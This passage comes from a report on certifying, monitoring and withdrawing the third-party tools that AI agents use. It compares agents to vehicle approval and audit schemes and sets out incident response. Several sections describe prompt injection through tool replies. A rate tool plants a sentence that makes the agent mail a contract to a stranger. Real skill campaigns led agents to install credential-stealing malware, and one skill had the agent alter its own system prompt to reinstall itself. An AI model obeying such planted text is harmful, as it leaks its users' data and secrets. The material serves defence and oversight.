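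| The contract contains no planted instruction | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No |

If M runs on its developer's machine, the lowest level is the only one for which the host can confirm every demand. The agent shows 360,000 euros, and the employee sends the mail. The check on R's rate would also have caught the developer who switched from 0.90 to 1.11.

The firm can reach the middle level by running its own reviewed and pinned copy of M. Software can then check that the running copy is the one somebody reviewed, even though it can't check M's honesty during the task.

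Unattended sending needs more preparation. Whoever manages the contract could sign the list of permitted recipients, so that an identifiable person is responsible for it. Nobody can reliably vouch for the contract's text, since the supplier probably wrote part of it. But the firm could have D return only the contract value from its accounts, as a number. The model would then never read the text, so the last demand would no longer apply. Writing out the demands is useful partly because it shows where a small change to the task makes a difficult check unnecessary.

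### Assumptions that a carmaker has to confirm

A car parts supplier may also develop a brake sensor before it has a customer or knows which car the sensor will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects the sensor will have to meet, and what it expects the rest of the car to do.

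The integrator, usually the carmaker, has to confirm those assumptions before relying on the supplier's safety work. Suppose the supplier assumed that the car would detect a lost signal within 50 milliseconds, but the carmaker's design takes 100. The carmaker then has to change its design, ask for a different sensor, or show that the delay does no harm, because the sensor's documents don't cover the slower detection.

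R's developer could write such a list with little effort. The developer might state that R's rates are daily averages and that the host should pass them to the model only as numbers. Even an unsigned list would help the firm, because the firm would know which conditions to check.

An agent has no integrator, which makes the assumptions harder to confirm. A carmaker's engineers confirm them once, perhaps over several months, and the company then builds thousands of cars to the same design. If the agent adds R during a task, the host has to confirm the assumptions in seconds, so software must be able to test each one or somebody must already have vouched for it.

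### Approval before sale or the maker's own word

In the European Union, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), an older rule on emergency braking, defines a type as vehicles that do not differ in essential respects, including the design of the braking system and any features that significantly influence its performance. One approval can therefore cover a very large number of vehicles.

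In the United States, vehicle manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some vehicles after they go on sale, and it can seek fines or order a recall. This gets vehicles to market sooner, but some defects are discovered only after the vehicles are on the road.

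Type approval would be hard to apply to a whole agent, because the model, the host, the tools and the permissions can all significantly affect its safety. If agents were classified the way the braking rule classifies vehicles, two colleagues with different plugins would have agents of different types, and an agent that added R would change type mid-task. Approving the host and the limits it enforces would be more practical, since these stay the same while the tools vary.

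Self-certification suits tools that change often, but it works only if someone can find and penalise a maker who certifies falsely. A carmaker has factories, dealers and a brand to lose, while R's developer may have only a GitHub account. OpenAI's identity check for plugin developers is therefore a sensible first step towards self-certification.

Regulators also require more than tests for the most complicated vehicles. For automated driving systems, an EU regulation supplements tests with documents in which the manufacturer must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users. A similar requirement would suit hosts, whose makers would have to explain why the limits should also hold in untested cases.

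### Updates to something already approved

Two United Nations regulations that took effect in 2021 deal with vehicles whose software changes after approval. The EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not take part in the UN's vehicle approval system.

Under UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, an authority has to certify a manufacturer's process for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, before the manufacturer can get a vehicle approved. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks on vehicles in use and report on them at least once a year. Security under the regulation is therefore continuing work for the company, as well as a property of the car on the day of the test.

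Under UN Regulation 156, a vehicle manufacturer must assess whether each software update affects any system that an authority has approved. If the approval no longer covers the changed system, the manufacturer needs an extended or new approval before releasing the update, and an identification number in the vehicle's software also changes. Other updates, such as a new map, don't need further approval. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the earlier software or enter a safe state.

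Sorting updates by their effect would also work well for tools. Correcting a spelling in R's description needn't invalidate its certificate, but adding a free-text field should. The workload looks manageable. At the rate Bharti measured, about 1,190 of 10,000 registry entries would change over 30 days, and 330 would have a new description. At an hour each, checking every changed entry would take between seven and eight full-time reviewers, and checking only the new descriptions would take two.

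Those figures leave out changes to code on remote servers. A carmaker prepares its own updates and knows what is in them, but a certifier would have to rely on R's developer to report each change, unless R's server used the kind of hardware attestation described for T.

### What carries over to agents

TIM is simpler to certify mainly because a baler can send a tractor only a few kinds of command. A command to drive at 8 kilometres an hour has one meaning, and the tractor can reject a speed it cannot safely reach. There is also a driver in the cab. Text from a tool has no fixed list of meanings, and the same sentence can be harmless in one task and work as an instruction in another.

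AEF also deals with a fairly small group. In 2019 it had 11 core members and 220 general members, and it could name them all, charge them fees and invite them to test events. An open tool registry has thousands of publishers, some identified only by an account name. AEF's rules also change slowly. According to AEF, the guideline for a second generation of TIM came out about five years after the first certifications.

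The safety levels would need rethinking even if those differences disappeared. In the baler example, weaker protection is acceptable in an open field because people are rarely near the tractor. This is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker can choose a session in which protection is weak. An agent that handles confidential contracts in only 0.1% of its sessions might still face most of its attacks in those sessions. A certificate for agents should therefore set the level of protection according to the harm an attacker could do, and state which attackers the certifier tested against.

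TIM's fixed meanings and its rule against connecting without a certificate transfer best. A group of host makers could start with tools that exchange only numbers, dates and choices from a list. A standard for exchange-rate tools could define the currency codes, the direction of the rate and the permitted error in a page or two. A laboratory could test R against the standard, and the host could reject any reply that didn't fit. R's replies could then contain no instructions, so the firm would need to know much less about R's developer.

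T could not fit into such a scheme because a translation agent has to receive and return free text. Its certificate would have to require that the text contain no planted instructions, which nobody can check reliably.

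## Choosing a certifier and judging its certificate

Someone has to issue a certificate for R, and the firm has to decide how much to rely on it. By late 2026, a developer could choose among several kinds of assurance. What the assessor examines varies among them more than one would guess from their badges.

### What each scheme examines

AIUC-1 comes closest to a certificate for an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025 with more than 50 controls on subjects such as security, reliability and privacy. Sensiba, an auditing firm, says an assessment starts with defining the product or agent and reviewing its architecture. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a structured audit combined with adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent. The full audit is annual, with technical retests every quarter.

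AIUC-1 is gaining customers and partners. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). A month earlier, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the main US accountants' body (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Their joint offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls. But AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, so it suits the translation agent T better than R, which only looks up a number.

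ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. ISO publishes the standard, and separate certification firms audit organisations against it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, writes in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* that ISO/IEC 42001 "demonstrates the management system exists". A company could hold this certificate and still publish a faulty R.

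The Cloud Security Alliance runs its own scheme, STAR for AI, with a public registry. Its list of security controls has 243 objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review (2026). At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about these controls without any outside audit. It can earn an extra badge, "Valid-AI-ted", if software validates the answers. Such software can catch a missing or vague answer, but it has little chance of catching a false one from the questionnaire alone. Level 2 requires an outside certificate for the company's management of AI or of information security. The alliance also lets companies with an AIUC-1 certificate display the AIUC-1 mark in the registry, so a listing may rest on quarterly test attacks or on the company's own answers.

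The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not certify agents, but its work could make certificates easier to compare. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST says it wants agents that people can adopt with confidence. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three strands: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

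The newest auditors will work for the companies that make the models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed in September 2026. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether a company's safety controls work, including controls against models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December 2026. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The firm may learn something from their work about the model inside its agent, but the audits aren't designed to cover R or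 M.

| What the certificate covers | Nearest scheme | What it can show the firm | What can change while it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management | ISO/IEC 42001 | R's maker has people and procedures for handling risk | R itself |
| A product | AIUC-1 | An agent resisted certain attacks | The customer's tools and permissions |
| A deployment | A custom assessment | The firm's agent was safe enough with D and M | Little, if the certificate names every part |

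A firm could have its own agent assessed as the "product", with its real tools and permissions. The resulting certificate would be the most useful one for the contract mail, but it would no longer cover the agent once the agent added R.

### Six questions about a certificate

Before relying on any of these certificates, a buyer should ask:

1. Which exact version did the certifier test, including the model and its standing instructions?
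2. Which tools did the agent have during the test, and did any of them return hostile text?
3. When was the test, and when does the certificate expire?
4. Who chose and paid the certifier, and what else does it sell to the same customer?
5. Who can revoke the certificate, and how would a host find out?
6. What does the certifier owe if it is wrong, and to whom?

Ada, a company that sells customer service agents, is a good test case for these questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* says that AIUC-1 verifies "a specific AI system or product" and involves quarterly red teaming, in which people or programs test the system by acting as attackers. This partly answers the first question, because the certificate covers a product rather than the whole company. But the same listing advertises agents that "continuously improve". If Ada released a new version every week,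 it would release 13 in a quarter, and the testers might attack only one. A buyer should ask which version they tested and which changes would trigger an earlier retest.

A customer service agent usually needs access to the buyer's own systems, such as order records or refunds, so the buyer should compare the systems its agent will connect to with those in the test. The buyer should also check the test's date. If tests are quarterly, the latest result should be no more than about three months old.

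Sensiba describes auditors who work with the applicant throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. This helps the applicant, but it can weaken the auditor's independence if the auditor then designs the repairs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator who helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny. Desai runs an auditing firm that sells AIUC-1 assessments, and so profits from stricter standards but also knows the business.

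A buyer isn't a party to the contracts between Ada, its auditor and AIUC, which will settle much of the last two questions. But the buyer can ask Ada to promise, in Ada's contract with the buyer, to report the loss of a certificate within a day and to pay for certain kinds of damage, and that promise may be worth more than the certificate.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* examines this using privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, whose customers were the websites it certified. Edelman compared sites with the seal against the rest of a list of about 500,000 popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's programs had visited the sites, downloaded their software and signed up with new email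 addresses to see how much spam arrived.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, whose operators have more opportunities to misbehave. Sites with a stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Edelman advised SiteAdvisor, and the measure doesn't exactly match what TRUSTe certified. A site could follow its privacy policy and still send spam if the policy allowed it. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign that a site was safe, and the comparison is a fair test of that.

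The cause is adverse selection: the worst sites had the most reason to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious one may need it to get any customers. Suppose that 250 of 10,000 tools (2.5%) are bad, and that developers apply for certificates for 30% of the bad tools but only 10% of the good ones. The certifier receives applications for 75 bad tools and 975 good ones. If it accepts them all, 7.1% of certified tools are bad. Even if it rejects no good tools, it has to reject 50 of the 75 bad ones to get back to 2.5%. If it rejects fewer, a buyer would do better choosing at random from all 10,000 tools.

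In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. AIUC-1's schedule of quarterly retests doesn't guarantee that they happen, so each one is worth verifying.

### DigiNotar and the certifier's own security

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google site. The security company Fox-IT investigated and found signs that the Google certificate had been used against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Whoever used it could probably read the Gmail of people at those addresses.

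DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. An Iranian user exposed the attack in late August after Chrome, which had pinned the keys for Google's sites, displayed a warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar had passed regular audits, but Fox-IT found outdated software on the company's public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. An auditor's approval of a certifier has the same limits as a certifier's approval of a tool, and adding another layer of approval doesn't remove them.

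The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites, which made DigiNotar harder to drop. At the government's request, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, at first exempted the government's certificates, but it withdrew the exemption within days. Hosts would face the same pressure if one certifier covered most of the tools their customers use. A host maker that relies on certificates should accept several certifiers from the start, so that it can drop one if necessary.

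### Announced visits to an implant factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to several hundred thousand women. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company's quality system, a requirement for selling the implants in the European Union. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland made eight visits, all announced. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors, and French authorities uncovered the fraud only in 2010.

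The women then had to establish whether a certifier owed anything to people who were not its customers. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation for patients to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later that year. In a case that about 2,700 women had brought, the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and more litigation followed.

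Whether a certifier is liable can therefore depend on the country, and settling the question may take more than a decade. If a certified R caused a leak, the supplier in the contract mail would be in the same position as the patients, because it didn't choose the certifier, pay it or see its report.

The case also shows the limits of certifying a management system. PIP had procedures and documents for inspectors to read, but its factory did not follow them. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could similarly find good procedures at R's developer without examining what R's server returns. Newer EU rules require certifiers of medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. Unannounced checks are easier with software, since a tester can call R at any time under an ordinary customer's name.

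### When certifiers report the truth

Defenders of certification reply that these failures came from badly designed incentives, and that a certifier works well if its customer doesn't choose it, if someone checks its work, or if it is penalized for mistakes. The best evidence concerns the first two conditions together. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Auditors hired this way reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did.

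For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed the arrangement:

- They assigned an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an agent. Still, the auditors needed no new skills to report much more honestly, so the old arrangement must have caused much of the false reporting.

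Separate evidence from financial auditing gives some support for inspecting certifiers. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the US audit regulator inspect them and some in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide.

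There is less evidence that liability improves certificates, although the reasoning is straightforward. Suppose a more careful audit of R would reduce the chance of a one-million-euro loss by one percentage point. A certifier that had to pay the whole loss would save 10,000 euros on average, so it could justify spending up to that amount on extra care. If its contract limited its liability to its fee of 5,000 euros, the same care would save it only 50 euros. A buyer who is told that a certifier is "liable" should therefore ask what the limit is. Whether insurance can cover losses above the limit is a question for the law of responsibility.

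### Licensed verifiers, government tests and self-declaration

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the required results, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would encourage the regulators to develop better tests, but it could also encourage leniency, since companies would still choose their own regulator. The proposal therefore depends on a government willing to withdraw licences.

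In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from lenient competitors who undercut them. The September accord has no such rules. Desai writes that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

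Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an organisation of their own to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. Shared funding would stop any one company from directly rewarding a lenient tester, though the companies could still press together for easy tests.

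Other proposals rely on accounting-style auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to accounting firms that verify safety procedures and legal compliance. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time of each event. This applies strongly to agents, because an auditor who arrives in March can't reconstruct what R returned in January unless the host kept the reply.

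Governments can test without earning a fee from the company, and they may know about threats that private testers don't. The US has so far kept such testing voluntary. Fortune (2026) describes the June 2026 order on frontier models as a voluntary collaboration with AI companies, and PPC Land reports that the signed version shortened the draft's 90-day review period to 30 days. Even 30 days would be too long for tools, since about one in eight registry entries changes within that time.

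| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Specialists who can lose their licence | Companies may pick the most lenient | Agents that handle confidential data |
| Government tests | No fee from the company under test | Slow, with limited staff | The most capable models |
| Self-declaration | Cheap enough for every tool and update | Liars can declare too | Tools with narrow, testable outputs |

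Speed is a problem for all three. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Self-declaration is the quickest. It would probably be enough for R if someone regularly compared R's rates with another source and removed R for false claims. It would be a poor choice for T, because a customer can't easily test whether T keeps copies of contracts.

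The Gujarat experiment suggests a fairly simple arrangement for agents like T. A host maker could collect fees from all the developers in its directory, assign a licensed laboratory to each product at random, and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the tests. The host maker would have to publish the results, so that it couldn't quietly ignore bad ones. Cost is the main difficulty. Desai warns that expensive assessments would exclude smaller companies, and many tool developers earn nothing from their work. Fees that rise with a tool's use would let these developers take part and put most of the money into testing the tools that could harm the most people.

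## Detecting a bad tool and withdrawing it

Suppose R passes every test and the firm uses it for months. Then R starts adding an instruction to its replies for the agent to copy a second address into the next email. R's name, address and definition stay the same, so the firm's admission checks would not detect the change. The firm has to notice it, stop R, find out what leaked and tell the people affected.

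### Noticing that R has changed

R's replies are easy to monitor because they should contain only a rate. The host can raise an alarm if a reply contains anything else, or if the agent emails an address it has never used before. For tools with less regular output, the firm can plant bait, such as a fake contract containing an email address created for this purpose. Nobody has a reason to write to that address, so a message arriving there suggests that the contract has leaked.

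Zenity (2026), a security company, describes a free service called AI Total that uses bait in a similar way. A live agent runs a skill in a sandbox containing fake credentials and files. The firm could repeat a test like this every week, though a tool that misbehaves only for certain customers would still pass.

The first warning will often come from outside the firm, so the firm needs to know which tools it runs. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of every tool's source repository, commit, version and package hash, which lets a firm check a newly reported tool against its systems in minutes.

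### The smallest useful log

An inventory would show that the firm uses R, but not which mails R affected. For that, the host has to record every call. Here is a minimal log for three sessions:

| Time | Session | Tool and version | Input | Reply or recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:01 | 41 | R, definition 7c1e | USD/EUR, Monday | "0.90" |
| Mon 09:02 | 41 | D, package a93f | Contract 118 | Contract 118, version 3 |
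| Mon 09:04 | 41 | M, package 20bb | Mail 5501 | Supplier |
| Tue 14:10 | 42 | R, definition 7c1e | USD/EUR, Tuesday | "0.90" and the hostile sentence |
| Tue 14:11 | 42 | D, package a93f | Contract 204 | Contract 204, version 1 |
| Tue 14:12 | 42 | M, package 20bb | Mail 5502 | Supplier, unknown address |
| Tue 16:30 | 43 | R, definition 7c1e | USD/EUR, Tuesday | "0.90" and the hostile sentence |
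| Tue 16:31 | 43 | D, package a93f | Contract 118 | Contract 118, version 3 |
| Tue 16:33 | 43 | M, package 20bb | Mail 5503 | Supplier |

The firm can trace the leak in four steps:

1. Find R's first hostile reply, at 14:10 on Tuesday.
2. List the sessions in which R's text reached the model from then on: 42 and 43.
3. List what D returned in those sessions. Contracts 204 and 118 were at risk.
4. List everything the agent sent after R's reply, with its destination. Only mail 5502 went to a stranger.

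In session 43 the model evidently ignored the instruction. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the firm also has to check any later session in which the agent read notes from session 42 or 43.

R's definition has the same hash on both days, so the version column does not show when R turned bad. The log therefore has to keep R's replies in full. A hash of each reply would be useless, since it changes whenever the exchange rate does. For D, the document's name and version are enough, and leaving out the text keeps the log from becoming a second store of secrets. The firm should also copy each outgoing mail to an archive, so that it can read what mail 5502 disclosed.

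The agent must not be able to edit the log, or a hijacked agent could erase the evidence. The firm should also keep the log for longer than a month or so, because malicious tools can go unnoticed for longer than that. Zenity found one malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs that had gone undetected for several months.

### Stopping R and limiting the damage

The host should first block R in every session, including those already running. It should also end any session that has received a hostile reply, because R's sentence stays in the text the model is reading even after R is removed. The firm also has to clean saved notes and standing instructions. Zenity describes a skill that tells the agent to change its system prompt so that the agent reinstalls the skill if somebody deletes it. Before deleting anything, the firm should save a copy as evidence.

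Which credentials to revoke depends on where R ran. A remote R received only what the host sent it, perhaps an access key for its own service. A downloaded R could have read any file its sandbox allowed. If it had no sandbox, those files could include passwords and cloud keys. Island advises companies to isolate an infected machine and revoke browser sessions, access tokens and permissions that let one service act in another. Changing passwords alone is not enough, because the malware Island studied steals sessions that are already logged in.

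The firm should then tell the supplier which contract leaked, when, and to what address. It shouldn't wait to finish investigating, because someone who has the contract could send the supplier a convincing request to change its bank details. The firm should also report R to the registry and the host's maker, since other firms may be using R.

### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

Two campaigns in 2026 show how far hostile tools can spread before anyone withdraws them. The first involved skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that an attacker cloned the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. The cloned skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were harmless at first. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that told agents to download and run a program,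 which sent passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets to the attacker.

By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across this family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports these as downloads. The figure is a poor guide to the number of victims because Vercel counts every install, so someone who installed several of the skills was counted several times. The registry listed six skills from the family on 11 July. If everyone installed all six, 1.7 million installs would mean about 283,000 installations of the family. Some installs happened before the skills became malicious, and an agent opened the document containing the harmful instructions only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs confirmed that the malware worked in its own tests but does not know how many people it affected.

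The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but both recorded downloads until 26 July. The hostile skills stayed on skills.sh for about 22 days, until Zenity Labs reported them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, then removed them within 12 hours, so most of the delay was in detection.

### Fake repositories posing as tools

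The second campaign, which Island calls FakeGit, used about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers for services such as Gmail and Databricks. Their instructions led to a ZIP file containing malware that steals passwords and sessions. Island also found more than 600 listings for these fake tools in public registries. Some listings reproduced the attacker's instructions and download link.

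Island measured more than 14 million downloads, but these came from about 200 repositories across the whole operation. One of the largest counts, 149,015, was for a supposed HTML parser, not an agent tool. GitHub publishes no download count for thousands of other repositories. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people downloaded fake agent tools, and Island gives no number of victims.

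Island's tests are more informative about agents. When researchers asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious repository. Claude Code found a malicious skill while searching for something else to install. In one run it repeated the skill's installation instructions, but in others it recognised the danger. Island sells a browser for companies, so it benefits from such warnings. A few prompts also aren't enough to measure how often agents make this mistake.

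### Why a removed tool keeps running

Removing R from the official registry only marks its entry as deleted. Under the MCP Registry moderation policy, other lists "may" then drop the entry but don't have to. According to Model Context Protocol, developers cannot currently delete their own entries, so a developer who discovers a compromised version needs the maintainers' help to withdraw it.

None of this stops R itself, which keeps responding to requests if it is remote and keeps running if it was downloaded. A host can reduce the delay by checking the registry every hour for changed entries and blocking any with the status "deleted". This protects the firm only if the host's maker has built the check and the maintainers have learned that R is bad.

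Copied skills are harder to withdraw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that users copy skills into their own systems, and that the skills framework has no way to revoke those copies. After the Paperclip skills disappeared from skills.sh, copies of their instructions could remain in other repositories, other lists and users' machines. In February 2026, researchers documented more than 30 malicious skills from an earlier campaign, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found some of them still available when they wrote their report.

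The best measurement of leftover copies comes from Go, a programming language whose developers often download code through a proxy run by Google. The proxy keeps old versions so that a program builds the same way even if an author deletes the source. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) identified 2,289 malicious versions of Go modules. Of those that had disappeared from GitHub, at least 99.4% were still available through the proxy. Pinning depends on old versions staying available, so a proxy like this needs a separate way to block malicious ones. After the researchers reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions.

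npm replaces some malicious packages with empty placeholders so that attackers can't reuse the names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that language models suggested 13 npm names that already belonged to such placeholders. An agent that picks packages from memory may therefore request one that npm has already withdrawn.

### How fast other systems withdraw bad products

For popular packages, removal usually takes hours. The 41 malicious npm and PyPI releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the removal time is known. These were well-documented attacks, often on packages with many users, so obscure malicious tools may stay online longer. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was nine days old when OSV listed it.

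In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. These times exclude the period before someone reports the package. In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs did not pin a version and so fetched the latest one.

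Phone makers can also act on apps already installed. Google says Play Protect, its malware scanner for Android, may warn the user about a harmful app, disable it or remove it automatically.

Vehicle recalls are much slower because the owner usually has to bring the vehicle in. Of the vehicles that major US light-vehicle makers recalled between 2014 and 2018, 60% had received the remedy by the fifth quarter, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). More recent figures come from Recall Masters, which sells recall services. Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds* cites its finding that many 2025 recalls passed 90% completion within the first year. But Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) reports that completion has historically stalled between 75% and 87%.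 If that happened to the 28 million vehicles recalled in 2025, between 3.6 and 7 million would stay unrepaired.

| Power | npm and PyPI | Google Play Protect | US vehicle recalls | MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new copies at the source | Yes | Yes, for apps on Google Play | Yes, for new vehicles at dealers | No |
| Disable copies in use | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reach each owner | No | Yes, on the phone | Yes, through the manufacturer | No |
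| Require a free remedy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Track how many remain | No | Periodic scans | Completion reports | No |

The MCP registry has none of the five powers, and giving it all of them would be unwise. If it could disable tools everywhere, an intruder or a false alarm could stop work at thousands of firms. Host makers are better placed to disable tools, because calls pass through their programs and they can quickly restore a tool disabled by mistake. Giving the registry the power to notify would be safer. For example, it could let hosts subscribe to warnings about the tools they use.

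### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, software companies could mostly choose whether to disclose vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected hardware to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. According to TechTarget, such incidents can involve compromised sensitive data or malicious code in a product.

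The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. A single online platform sends the report to a national security response team and, in most cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

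A complaint from the firm could start the 24-hour reporting period for R's developer. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer complaint or media report counts the same as the manufacturer's own discovery. The reporting duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The firm has no duty to report R under the Act because it only uses R, but data protection law may require it to report a leak of personal data.

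Many tools have only one maintainer, so it matters whether the Act covers small developers. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that 84% of the packages with a known number of maintainers listed only one. The Act applies to anyone who supplies a covered product on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, including developers who are small or based outside the EU. Standalone software can be a covered product.

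If R's developer sells R as a downloadable program, the reporting duty therefore applies even to a one-person business. The Act exempts small and very small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. A hobbyist who publishes R as free, open-source software and earns nothing from it is generally outside the Act. But the Act can still apply if a developer gives R away to attract customers for a paid service.

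It is less certain whether the Act covers a remote R. The Act covers online processing that a manufacturer provides as a necessary part of its own product, such as the server behind a phone app. If R's developer supplies only an online service, with nothing to download, R probably falls outside the Act. The developer could then have a reporting duty if it sold the exchange-rate tool as a package, but not if it ran the same tool on a remote server, even though the firm can inspect only the package.

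The reporting duty also depends on the developer's honesty. If someone had broken into R's server, an honest developer covered by the Act would have to report it. A developer who had added the hostile sentence deliberately would be unlikely to report it, so the authorities would have to learn of it from a customer such as the firm.

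## Assigning legal responsibility for harm

Once the firm has blocked R and warned the supplier, somebody has to bear the cost of the leak. Regulations such as the EU's AI Act set duties in advance and let authorities fine companies that neglect them, but a fine goes to the state and does not compensate the supplier. Liability law determines who has to compensate whom. The result depends heavily on who suffered the loss and what they lost, so a claim over a leaked business contract can end quite differently from one over a consumer's deleted photographs.

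### Written agreements under the AI Act

The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. For the contract mail, the host maker is the provider and the firm is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, document the design, and build in logging and human oversight. Their deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

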